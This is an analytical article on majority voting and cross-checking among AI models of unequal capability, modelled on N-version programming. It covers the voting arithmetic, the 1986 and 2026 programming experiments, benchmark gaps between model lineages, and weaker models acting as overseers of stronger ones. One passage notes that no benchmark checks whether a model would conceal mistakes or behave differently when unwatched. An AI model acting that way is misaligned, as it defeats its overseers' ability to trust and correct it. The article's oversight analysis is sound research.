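# Voting and cross-checking among AI models of unequal capability, compared with N-version programming

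## N-version programming and the assumption of comparable versions

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. Several teams, working independently, each write a program to the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Each program is called a "version", and N is the number of versions, usually two, three or four in practice. Engineers have applied the method to flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection.

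An operator can use AI models in much the same way, by asking models from several developers the same question and taking the majority answer, or by having one developer's model check the work of another's. The analogy is imperfect because the simplest argument for N-version programming assumes that the versions are about equally good, while AI models from different developers can differ a great deal in capability. Two weaker models may then outvote a better one, or a weaker model may judge a stronger one's work.

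### Origins and purpose

The idea of repeating a calculation by separate routes is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, which recommended giving the same computation to separate "computers" (people), preferably using different methods. Algirdas Avizienis began developing the modern form at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975, and his group first called it redundant programming. Liming Chen and Avizienis published the first detailed accounts in 1977 and 1978, by which time it was called N-version programming.

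Chen and Avizienis adapted N-version programming from a hardware technique. Designers of critical computers already ran three copies of a circuit and took the majority signal, which works well against physical wear because two copies seldom wear out at the same moment. A software bug is instead a design fault, so three copies of a program all contain it and fail on the same input. Chen and Avizienis therefore proposed writing each version separately, and conjectured that teams working independently would rarely introduce identical faults.

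In Avizienis's account of the mature process, a coordinating team first writes the specification, which sets out what the program must do and leaves the programmers as free as possible in how they do it. The specification also fixes the points at which a voter will compare outputs, and how far two numbers may differ and still count as agreeing. The programming teams may not talk to one another. They send questions in writing to the coordinating team, which replies either to the team that asked or to all of them. Each finished version must pass an acceptance test before it joins the system. The versions then run in parallel under a supervisory program that collects their outputs and checks whether they agree.

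Comparing two versions is enough to detect a failure, but not to tell which version failed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if the versions disagree. With three or more versions, a system can follow the majority and keep working through a failure.

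The main purpose of N-version programming was to survive design faults that testing had missed, but some people also hoped to save money. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis's suggestion that combining versions that had not been fully verified might both lower cost and raise reliability. Their earlier paper mentions a bolder proposal to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. On this view, no single version had to be excellent, because voting would make the combined system reliable.

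### The arithmetic of three versions

How much reliability a vote supplies is easy to calculate under two assumptions. Suppose that each of three versions fails on a randomly chosen input with the same probability p, and that the versions fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input makes another's failure there neither more nor less likely. The system fails when at least two versions fail. A particular pair fails while the third version succeeds with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability p³. Adding these gives

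3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01 the result is 0.000298, or about three failures in ten thousand inputs, compared with a hundred for a single version. A table in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) gives the corresponding reliability of 99.970% for a system of three versions that are each 99% reliable.

The formula is slightly pessimistic because it counts every double failure as a system failure, even when the two failing versions produce different wrong outputs and leave the voter with no majority. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, also count this case as a failure, on the conservative view that a critical system may have no safe fallback. The issue doesn't arise for yes-or-no outputs, because any two wrong answers agree.

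Subtracting the system's failure probability from that of a single version leaves p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive whenever p lies between zero and one half. Under these assumptions, the vote is therefore more reliable than every one of its members, provided that each is right more often than wrong. This holds for every member because all the versions are equally reliable, so the vote never overrules a version that is better than the others.

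Now let the three versions fail with different probabilities a, b and c, still independently. The same counting gives a system failure probability of

ab + ac + bc − 2abc,

which shrinks to the textbook formula when a, b and c all equal p. Equal quality enters at that step and nowhere else. A few cases, each with an average failure probability of 0.01, show what the step hides.

| Failure probabilities of the three versions | Vote fails | Best version alone fails |
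|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.000298 | 0.01 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.019 | 0.000219 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001, 0.01, 0.0199 | 0.000202 | 0.0001 |

As the versions differ more in quality around the same average, the vote gets slightly better, so assuming equal quality is safe for anyone who needs only a cautious estimate of the system's reliability. But the best version improves much faster than the vote does, and in the last row it fails half as often alone as the three do together. The equal-quality formula works for comparing a vote with an average version, but it doesn't show whether the vote is worse than the best one.

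### Equal quality in the early literature

It was reasonable to expect the versions of one project to be roughly comparable, because the teams worked from one specification, usually had similar training, and had to pass the same kind of test. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows the limits of this reasoning. Their programmers were all students at two universities, but their previous work in computing ranged from none to more than ten years. The acceptance test consisted of 200 randomly generated cases, with a fresh set for each program so that a shared test would not filter out shared faults. A program that failed on one input in twenty would have almost no chance of passing. One that failed on one input in a thousand would pass about 82% of the time, and one that failed on one in a hundred thousand would nearly always pass. A test of that size screens out poor versions, but the failure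 rates of those that pass could still differ a hundredfold without anyone noticing.

In the main papers, the assumption that versions are equally good is a convenience, and in one case it becomes advice.

McAllister and colleagues make the assumption of comparable versions most explicit. They give every version the same reliability "for tractability", and later call this an approximation because they expect reliability to vary around some average in practice. They then simulate this variation. In one example, five versions average 95% reliability and range from about 88% to 99.999%. A majority vote among them is 99.953% reliable, which is better than the 99.884% that five equal versions would achieve but worse than the best version alone. Dropping the two weakest versions raises the vote's reliability to 99.979%, still below that of the best version. They conclude that a designer working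 with highly reliable components should look for a well-balanced set "of nearly equal reliability", so the assumption they made to simplify the algebra becomes a condition for the method to work at its best.

Eckhardt and Lee make a weaker assumption. They treat each version as a random draw from the programs that a population of programmers might write to the specification. The versions are then equal only in expectation, and one finished version may be much better than another. Equality in expectation is enough for the textbook formula to give the average over many such systems. If the draws are independent, the average of the product ab is the product of the averages, so 3p² − 2p³ holds with p as the population's average failure probability, as long as the finished programs also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee call the general version of the formula "computationally convenient" because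 its only input is an average. That average does not show how good any particular system is, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, regard this gap as a key problem for anyone who has to vouch for a real system.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) takes the same shortcut in a slightly different calculation, using one probability for all three versions. It defines p as the probability that a version has no faults, and gives the chance that a random trio contains a fault-free majority as p²(3 − 2p).

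Avizienis, one of the founders of N-version programming, set out rules that require isolation between teams and variety, which may extend to the programmers' training and experience as well as to languages, algorithms and tools. The rules do not require the versions to be equally reliable. A project that follows them and deliberately hires teams with different backgrounds is more likely to end up with versions of different quality. Avizienis also says that the UCLA group played down numerical predictions of reliability while the process was still changing, because the results of any one exercise reflected the specification and programmers used.

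Equal quality was never a finding about software, and hardly anyone argued over it. The argument was about the other assumption, that versions fail independently. The two are easily confused because the textbook formula needs both, but either can hold without the other. Three copies of one program are equal in quality but always fail together, so if the program fails on one input in a hundred, the vote does too. The versions in the last row of the table above are fully independent but very unequal, and there the vote works as intended but does worse than the best version alone. Knight and Leveson tested independence on 27 programs and rejected it at the 99% confidence level. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown why this should be expected, because even programs written in isolation tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Neither result bears on whether the versions were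 equally good.

### From software versions to AI lineages

The closest equivalent of a version in AI is a lineage, meaning the successive models that one developer trains with its own data, methods and staff. Anthropic's Claude models form one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models another. In any group of models, the *leading model* is the most capable one for a given task, and a *trailing model* is a less capable one from another lineage. The *capability gap* is the difference between their accuracy or task success on the same task. A model that leads on one kind of task may trail on another, so these terms are not a general ranking of developers.

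Part of the case for separate versions also applies to AI models. Asking the same model three times is a little like running three copies of a program. The answers may vary somewhat, but all three runs share whatever the model has learned wrongly. A model from another lineage was built by different people who made different choices, which is the reason to hope that it makes different mistakes.

Voting among AI models lacks much of the discipline of N-version programming, which keeps its teams apart and records what passes between them. AI developers train on much the same public text, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, all of which threatens independence. The lack of a common specification also makes equal quality harder to achieve. Software teams aim at one stated function, and a coordinator can send back a version that falls short of it. Each AI developer sets its own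 goals, budget and release schedule, and builds for a market rather than for somebody else's voting system. Models don't have to pass a common acceptance test either. Developers report scores on shared benchmarks, but a low score doesn't exclude a model from the group. An operator who wants a minimum standard has to apply it to finished products, and as with the 200 test cases, models that meet the standard can still differ widely in quality.

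Before a software project begins, there is little reason to expect one team's program to be better than another's. Even afterwards, the programmers may not be able to tell. Those in Knight and Leveson's experiment estimated the reliability of their own programs at between 0.75 and 1.0, and most of the programs turned out to be more reliable than estimated. Giving each version one vote is reasonable when nobody knows which is best. With AI models, the operator often has a fair idea of which one is strongest on the task, and so has to justify letting the others overrule it.

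Voting also needs outputs that a program can match against each other, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice answers better than long plans or large pieces of code. For those, one model can act as a *checker*, a system that accepts or flags another's output without having to produce the answer itself. A precedent in software is the recovery block, which grew out of research Brian Randell started at Newcastle in 1970. One program runs at a time, a check examines its result, and a differently written program takes over if the result fails. Avizienis points out that errors the check misses trigger no recovery, so the quality of the check matters as much as that of the programs.

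Anyone who builds a group of AI models from different lineages therefore faces two questions that the textbook formula leaves out. The first is how a vote or a check affects the accuracy of the final result when some members are much better than others. The second is whether relying on diverse models means giving the less capable ones authority over the more capable ones. An *overseer* is the person or system that decides whether to accept a model's output or action. If the leading model cannot oversee itself, an overseer model from another lineage will be weaker than the model it oversees.

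## How unequal software versions were and how unequal AI models are

The harm a weak member can do to a vote, or a weak checker to a strong model's work, depends on how unequal the members are. Researchers have measured this inequality directly in two sets of programs written forty years apart to the same specification. For AI models, the best evidence is benchmark scores, which are rougher and go out of date within weeks.

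### The 27 programs of 1986

Knight and Leveson's 27 students each wrote a version of the same program. It reads a set of radar points, tests them against fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once every version had passed its acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran them on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's output.

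Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed 9,656 times, or on nearly one input in a hundred. The versions were unequal in quality even after an acceptance test. A program as unreliable as the worst one has about a one-in-seven chance of passing that test.

Even the six programs that passed every test may have differed in reliability. A program that fails on three inputs in a million has about a 5% chance of passing a million tests. A clean record therefore rules out higher failure rates with 95% confidence, but it can't be used to rank programs with lower ones.

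Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*N-version design Versus one Good Version*, 2000) calculated what voting would have achieved with these programs. A single program failed on average about 698 times in a million. Across all possible groups of three, the majority failed about 37 times in a million, a failure rate 19 times lower. When they removed the worst program, the single-program average fell by half, to 354, and the gain from voting fell to a factor of 11. That one program produced about half of all the failures, and much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting it.

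About a third of the programs failed less often than the average trio. Adding two voting partners to any of the six that never failed could only do harm, since the vote would be wrong whenever both partners failed in the same way.

### The 2026 repetition with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are models connected to tools for writing and running code. They used five agent systems and 23 models, and asked each model for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 attempts. The specification was the original one, and they kept the 200-case acceptance test and the million random inputs. (Their summary of the 1986 experiment counts 24 programs with failures, but the original paper reports 21.)

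They admitted 48 of the 69 attempts. Of the 21 they rejected, twelve had not produced the required program, five had produced programs that crashed immediately and four had produced programs that gave a wrong output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on a software engineering blog, points out that the agents got no chance to repair a rejected program.

Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed in the million tests. Two failed between 10 and 99 times, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the worst failed 10,469 times. It was slightly less reliable than the worst program of 1986, and it too passed all 200 acceptance cases.

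Pass rates on the acceptance test were also a poor guide to which agent system wrote the most reliable code. All six programs from Cursor passed, compared with 11 of 15 from OpenAI's Codex. But none of those 11 Codex programs failed any of the million tests, while every other system, including Cursor, had at least one program that did.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took the majority output of each. The mean number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for trios. The median was zero for both. More than half of the single programs had no failures, so voting could not improve on the typical one, but it reduced the effect of the worst programs, and no trio failed more than 419 times. The worst program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and voting nearly always overruled it.

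This is a gain over the average version but not over the best, because 27 programs had a perfect record and 5,452 of the trios did not.

Most of the failures that voting did not correct came from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did.

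Based on the published counts, 5,406 of the possible trios of the 48 programs include at least two of the 18 programs that failed between 100 and 1,000 times. That is almost exactly the number of trios that failed. It looks as though a trio failed when two of its members made the same mistake, however good the third was. In 4,131 of these trios, the third member is one of the 27 programs that never failed. If this reading is right, about three quarters of the failing trios contained a program that was always correct but was outvoted.

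Shared mistakes were common in both experiments. In the 2026 experiment, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. For the 1986 experiment, Shape of Code gives 1,255 such inputs, compared with an expected 127. Shape of Code also warns against concluding that agents write more reliable code than people, because human programmers in later experiments had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

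The 2026 results come from a single specification, with one program for each combination of agent system, model and language. Another run would give somewhat different counts. The models were also older than the current leaders. The newest from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Comparing a vote with the average version makes sense for someone who can't tell the versions apart. A project with a fixed budget has to choose instead between paying for several ordinary versions and spending all the money on one very good version. Boeing took roughly the single-version approach on the 777, while Airbus at least partly took the multiple-version approach.

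Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, favoured using several versions, especially where failure is expensive. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Hatton accepted that versions share faults but argued that voting among ordinary versions still improves reliability by more than the best development methods improve a single version, and that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

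Hatton's argument depends on the gain from voting holding up as the versions get better, and Littlewood and colleagues tested this on two datasets. With the 1986 programs, they removed the worst versions one at a time to imitate a better development process. The gain first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92 when only twelve programs were left, which broadly supports Hatton. A second experiment, with 20 versions and about 900,000 inputs each, gave the opposite result. Voting reduced failures 64-fold when simulated sensor faults raised the average version's failure rate to about 6,400 in a million, but only roughly halved them when that rate was 38 in a million.

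They concluded that the gain from voting can rise or fall as versions improve, and that it is very hard to predict which. The threefold gain of 2026 fits that conclusion better than it fits Hatton's. The average program was somewhat more reliable than in 1986, but voting helped far less because so many of the programs shared one fault.

Hatton compared ways to spend a development budget before any version existed. With AI models, the best model can already be bought, so how much worse voting could be than using that model alone depends on how much better it is than the others.

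### The gap between AI lineages in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October 2026, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50.

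That order changed a day later, on 28 October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on an earlier edition of the same index.

Carbon kept the lead for less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 points, compared with a median of 40 for models in its class. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) then placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's new model third with 61. Anyone who builds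 a voting system around the best model therefore has to keep checking which model is best.

These index totals can't go straight into a formula for voting because an index point is not a percentage point of accuracy. Results from the separate tests are better suited to that, and the table gives Artificial Analysis' October results on four of them. Open-weight models are those whose developers let anyone download and run them.

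| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to real software projects (FrontierCode 2.0) | 46% | 42% | 28% |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 59% | 63% | 34% |
| Expert reasoning and knowledge (HLE-Diamond) | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Hard physics problems (CritPt v2) | 61% | 72% | 45% |

The two leading lineages are 4 points apart on three of these tests and 11 apart on physics, and each leads on some of them. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests. One was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind the leader on the whole index but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and other work at a computer's command line.

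The top-ranked model can differ from one benchmark to another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it poor at software engineering.

The largest measured gap between the top lineages is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The same two models are eight points apart on the Intelligence Index, at 65 and 57. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also scored about 21% on the freelance projects, so the gap within Anthropic's lineage is about as large as the gap between the two lineages.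 Anthropic published the comparison shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Open-weight models are further behind. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the index, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z AI, scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36. Two weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 19 points higher than Kimi and 33 points higher than the downloadable models.

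These gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the previous edition of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader. The new edition uses harder tests, and 60% of its weight comes from tests with private questions or answers. The gap may look wider partly because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, though Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the change.

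The operator's settings can matter more than the choice of lineage. Developers let users choose how much computation a model spends on a problem, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 57 points at maximum effort and 43 at low effort. That 14-point difference is larger than any gap in November among the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A leading model run at low effort can easily become the weakest member of the group.

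Operators of AI models face a form of Hatton's choice because the models differ so much in price. Fable 5.2, the leader, costs $26.54 per index task at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and scores four points less, and in October GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55. For the price of one answer from Fable, an operator could buy four from Neon or about twenty from Sol. Whether several cheaper answers are better than one from Fable depends on how often the cheaper models make the same mistakes.

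AI models are also unequal in a different way from the programs of 1986. The best and worst of those programs differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, although one failed thousands of times and six never failed. On the physics test in the table, Opus 5.5 is 11 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, but it fails only about 1.4 times as often (39% against 28%). Benchmark designers choose tasks that models still get wrong, so failure rates in routine use will be lower. Neither the ratio nor the difference is enough on its own to predict whether a vote will beat its best member, because the other members must be close enough behind, and how close depends on the failure rates themselves.

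### From months of lag to difficulty of tasks

People often describe a gap between developers in months. The "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, helps convert that gap into the tasks a model can do. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a current doubling time for this horizon of about 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks.

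A lineage that followed the same trend six months behind the leader would be 6 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.67 doublings behind. Because 2 to the power 1.67 is about 3.2, the trailing model's time horizon would be a little under a third of the leader's. If the leader completes 24-hour tasks half the time, the trailing model would succeed equally often at tasks of about seven and a half hours. With a lag of one month, its horizon would be about 82% as long as the leader's.

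A developer that stays the same number of months behind the leader now has a larger gap in capability than it used to, because progress has sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, models six months behind could still handle tasks slightly more than half as long as the leader's.

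The gap in accuracy between the two models depends on the length of the task, so the calculation does not mean that the trailing model is right a third as often. Both models may nearly always succeed on tasks of a few minutes, where a vote between them would be close to a vote of equals, but the trailing model would usually fail on tasks near the leader's limit.

The doubling time is the more reliable of the two inputs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the ratio in the example between about 2.9 and 3.6. Horizon estimates for particular models are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra cites METR's early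 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the estimate of about five hours for the previous model. An operator can't safely infer the gap between two models by dividing one horizon by the other.

### Unreleased models

Public rankings may understate the leader's advantage, because developers use models internally before selling them. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October while only selected users had access to it. A developer that withholds its strongest model can also use it to build the next one.

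There is some evidence that this already speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

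The other companies would fall steadily behind if only the leader had this speed-up. The assessment covers one company, though, and its rivals also have strong models to use for research. Google rose from tenth place to first in eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead simply reinforces itself. The gap could widen, but the companies in the top places have kept changing so far, according to the public record.

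### How many lineages are close to the leader

There is no agreed definition of a near-peer. If it means a lineage whose best public model is within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index, then Anthropic, which led with 65 points in mid-November 2026, had two near-peers, OpenAI with about 62 and Google with 61. On 27 October there was only one near-peer, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and nobody else scored above 50. Meta, Moonshot and the rest would have needed to gain at least ten points in a few weeks to become near-peers.

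How the models compare depends on the task. On a test of long office assignments in October, models from Moonshot, Meta and SpaceXAI all scored above Gemini 4 Carbon, which then led the overall index. In November, Artificial Analysis found Google's Neon nearly level with Anthropic's two best models as coding agents, with 59 points to their 58 each.

It is therefore reasonable to estimate that three lineages, including the leader, are at the front for general work, with more on some tasks and fewer on others. Three is just enough for a majority vote. An operator who wants a fourth or fifth lineage, or who can't use one of the three because of price or access, will usually have to include a clearly weaker model.

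### Capability and trustworthiness

These scores measure what a model can do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an operator can rely on it. A checker or overseer must be both capable and reliable.

A model can rise on the index while guessing more often when it does not know the answer, because avoiding such guesses counts for only 5% of the score. One of the index's nine tests asks factual questions and records how often a model guesses in this way, which Artificial Analysis calls its hallucination rate. In October the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon had the lowest rate of any model, though it was eight points behind the leader on the index. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model scored five points higher on the index but had a hallucination rate of 59%.

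Guessing is a fairly mild fault that a test can catch. None of the nine tests checks whether a model would conceal a mistake or behave differently when it believed nobody was watching, so the scores do not show whether a model is safe or dangerous. An operator who gives the leading model more authority because of its scores is trusting it to be safe without evidence from these tests.

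## When a majority vote lets weaker models overrule a better one

Suppose an operator asks one leading model and two trailing models the same yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer. The leading model is right with probability a, each trailing model is right with probability w, and their errors are independent. The majority answer differs from the leading model's only when both trailing models disagree with it.

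That can happen in two ways. If the leading model is wrong and both trailing models are right, which has probability (1 − a)w², the vote corrects an error. If the leading model is right and both trailing models are wrong, which has probability a(1 − w)², the vote throws away a correct answer. Adding the first to the leading model's accuracy and subtracting the second gives the accuracy of the vote:

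a + (1 − a)w² − a(1 − w)² = 2aw + w² − 2aw².

The vote therefore beats the leading model alone exactly when (1 − a)w² is larger than a(1 − w)², which rearranges to

a/(1 − a) < (w/(1 − w))².

The left side is the leading model's odds of being right, which are 99 to 1 for a model with 99% accuracy. The right side is the product of the two trailing models' odds, and the rule holds even if their accuracies differ.

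In *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026) prove the same condition in a different algebraic form. They call the damage "anchor corruption", where the anchor is the strongest model in the group.

### A leading model that is right 99% of the time

With a = 0.99, the leading model makes 100 errors in 10,000 questions. The table shows how two partners of different quality affect its answers.

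| Accuracy of each trailing model | Errors corrected per 10,000 | Correct answers overruled per 10,000 | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 25 | 0.9966 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 99 | 0.9882 |
| 0.80 | 64 | 396 | 0.9568 |

The vote is as accurate as the leading model alone when each trailing model's accuracy is about 0.909, which puts its odds of being right at the square root of 99, or about 9.95 to 1. Trailing models at 0.90 make the vote slightly less accurate than the leading model alone, and at 0.80 they make it wrong more than four times as often.

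Most of the change comes from the third column. Weaker partners still correct a good share of the leading model's errors, but it makes only 100. They can also outvote it on the 9,900 answers it gets right, and the chance of that happening on any one answer grows with the square of the partners' failure rate.

A better leading model raises the standard that its partners must meet:

| Accuracy of the leading model | Break-even accuracy of two equal partners |
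|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.604 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 |
| 0.999 | 0.969 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 |

Upgrading the leading model can therefore make a useful vote harmful. When a leading model at 0.97 votes with two partners at 0.90, the vote reaches 0.985. If the operator replaces the leading model with one at 0.99 and keeps the partners, the vote rises only to 0.988, below the new model's 0.99 alone.

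A very reliable leading model can gain from voting with partners whose failure rate is up to roughly the square root of its own. If it fails once in 10,000 questions, its partners can fail nearly a hundred times as often. A model that fails on 30% of questions needs partners that fail on no more than about 40%. Partners therefore have to be nearly as good as the leading model on hard tasks, which is where the gaps between lineages are widest.

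In the October physics scores, GPT-6 Astra got 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 61%. If these had been yes-or-no questions and errors had been independent, a majority vote of one model with Astra's accuracy and two with Opus's would have scored 71.5%, slightly below the stronger model alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem with unequal voters

The usual mathematical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

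*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises later work showing that, under mild conditions, the majority of a very large independent group is still almost certain to be right when voters differ in ability, provided the average voter is right more than half the time. A small group has no such guarantee, and adding much less competent voters can lower its accuracy before greater numbers start to help.

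If the leading model has an accuracy of 0.99, adding two partners at 0.80 lowers the accuracy of the majority vote to 0.957. The vote's accuracy then rises to 0.971 with four partners, 0.982 with six and 0.989 with eight, and it passes the leading model's only with ten, at 0.993. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, the vote does eventually improve on the leading model, but this requires ten weaker models that make their mistakes independently, and it would be hard to find that many.

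Results that favour unequal groups often come from comparing them with something other than their best member. *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews a theorem that a jury of unequal members does better than a jury of equal members with the same average competence, because the members above the average gain more influence over the outcome than those below it lose. The earlier table of three versions showed the same effect, but the best version improved much faster than the vote.

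*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with five voters in which a simple majority is more accurate than the average member but less accurate than the best one. Two voters with 90% accuracy and three with 60% produce this pattern. Their average accuracy is 72% and their majority is right 87.7% of the time, so either of the two best voters would do better alone.

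### How many answers are possible

A yes-or-no question is the worst case for the better model, because two weaker models that are both wrong necessarily agree. On a question with many possible answers, they may give different wrong answers, which don't form a majority.

*LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) describes a system in which three models vote on how to split printed mathematics reviews into separate documents. If all three differ, the system keeps the best model's answer. Voting can therefore do worse than the best model only if the other two make the same mistake on a document that the best model got right.

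If s is the probability that two wrong trailing answers match, the chance of overruling a correct leading model falls from a(1 − w)² to a(1 − w)²s. The chance of correcting its errors stays the same, because right answers always match. For a leading model at 0.99 and two partners at 0.80, the results are:

| Possible answers | Chance that two wrong answers match | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
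| Two | 1 | 0.9568 |
| Four, wrong ones equally likely | 1/3 | 0.9832 |
| Ten, wrong ones equally likely | 1/9 | 0.9920 |
| Open question, wrong answers never match | 0 | 0.9964 |

The vote is as accurate as the better model alone when the two weaker models' wrong answers match about 16% of the time. The same two models can therefore help on a calculation with an open answer and do harm when the question is whether an action is safe or unsafe, because two wrong answers to that question always match. An overseer's verdict is often a choice between two such options.

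In a 1987 NASA-funded report, McAllister and colleagues worked out a related threshold for software. They assumed that a program has r possible outputs and that its versions are equally reliable, fail independently and are equally likely to produce any of the wrong outputs. The voter takes the most common output, even if it has less than half the votes, and breaks ties at random. They proved that adding versions makes the system better if each version's reliability is above 1/r and worse if it is below.

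The threshold is Condorcet's one half with two possible outputs and one third with three. If three versions that are each right 40% of the time vote on a yes-or-no output, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one version alone. With three possible outputs, a vote among three such versions is right 45% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is right 53% of the time. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) cites a similar extension of Condorcet's theorem by List and Goodin, in which voters may be right less than half the time as long as each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

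The 1/r threshold shows whether adding voters helps, but not whether the vote is more reliable than its best member. In one of the simulations by McAllister and colleagues, five versions with four possible outputs had reliabilities from 36% to 82%. Requiring an absolute majority gave a system that was right 73.5% of the time, less often than the best version, while taking the most common output raised this to 85.1%, slightly above the best version.

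All of these calculations assume that wrong answers spread evenly, and that is their weak point. McAllister and colleagues simulated what happens when they don't. A system of five versions, each 95% reliable, failed about 6 times in 100,000 when there were four possible outputs and the wrong ones were equally likely. With eleven possible outputs, but nearly all failures producing the same wrong one, the system failed 116 times in 100,000, the same rate as with a yes-or-no output. Having many possible outputs gives little protection if one wrong output is much more likely than the rest.

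Language models do often seem to choose the same wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law and found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At that rate, two models that both got a question wrong would give the same answer about three quarters of the time, far above the 16% at which the vote in the table breaks even. The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

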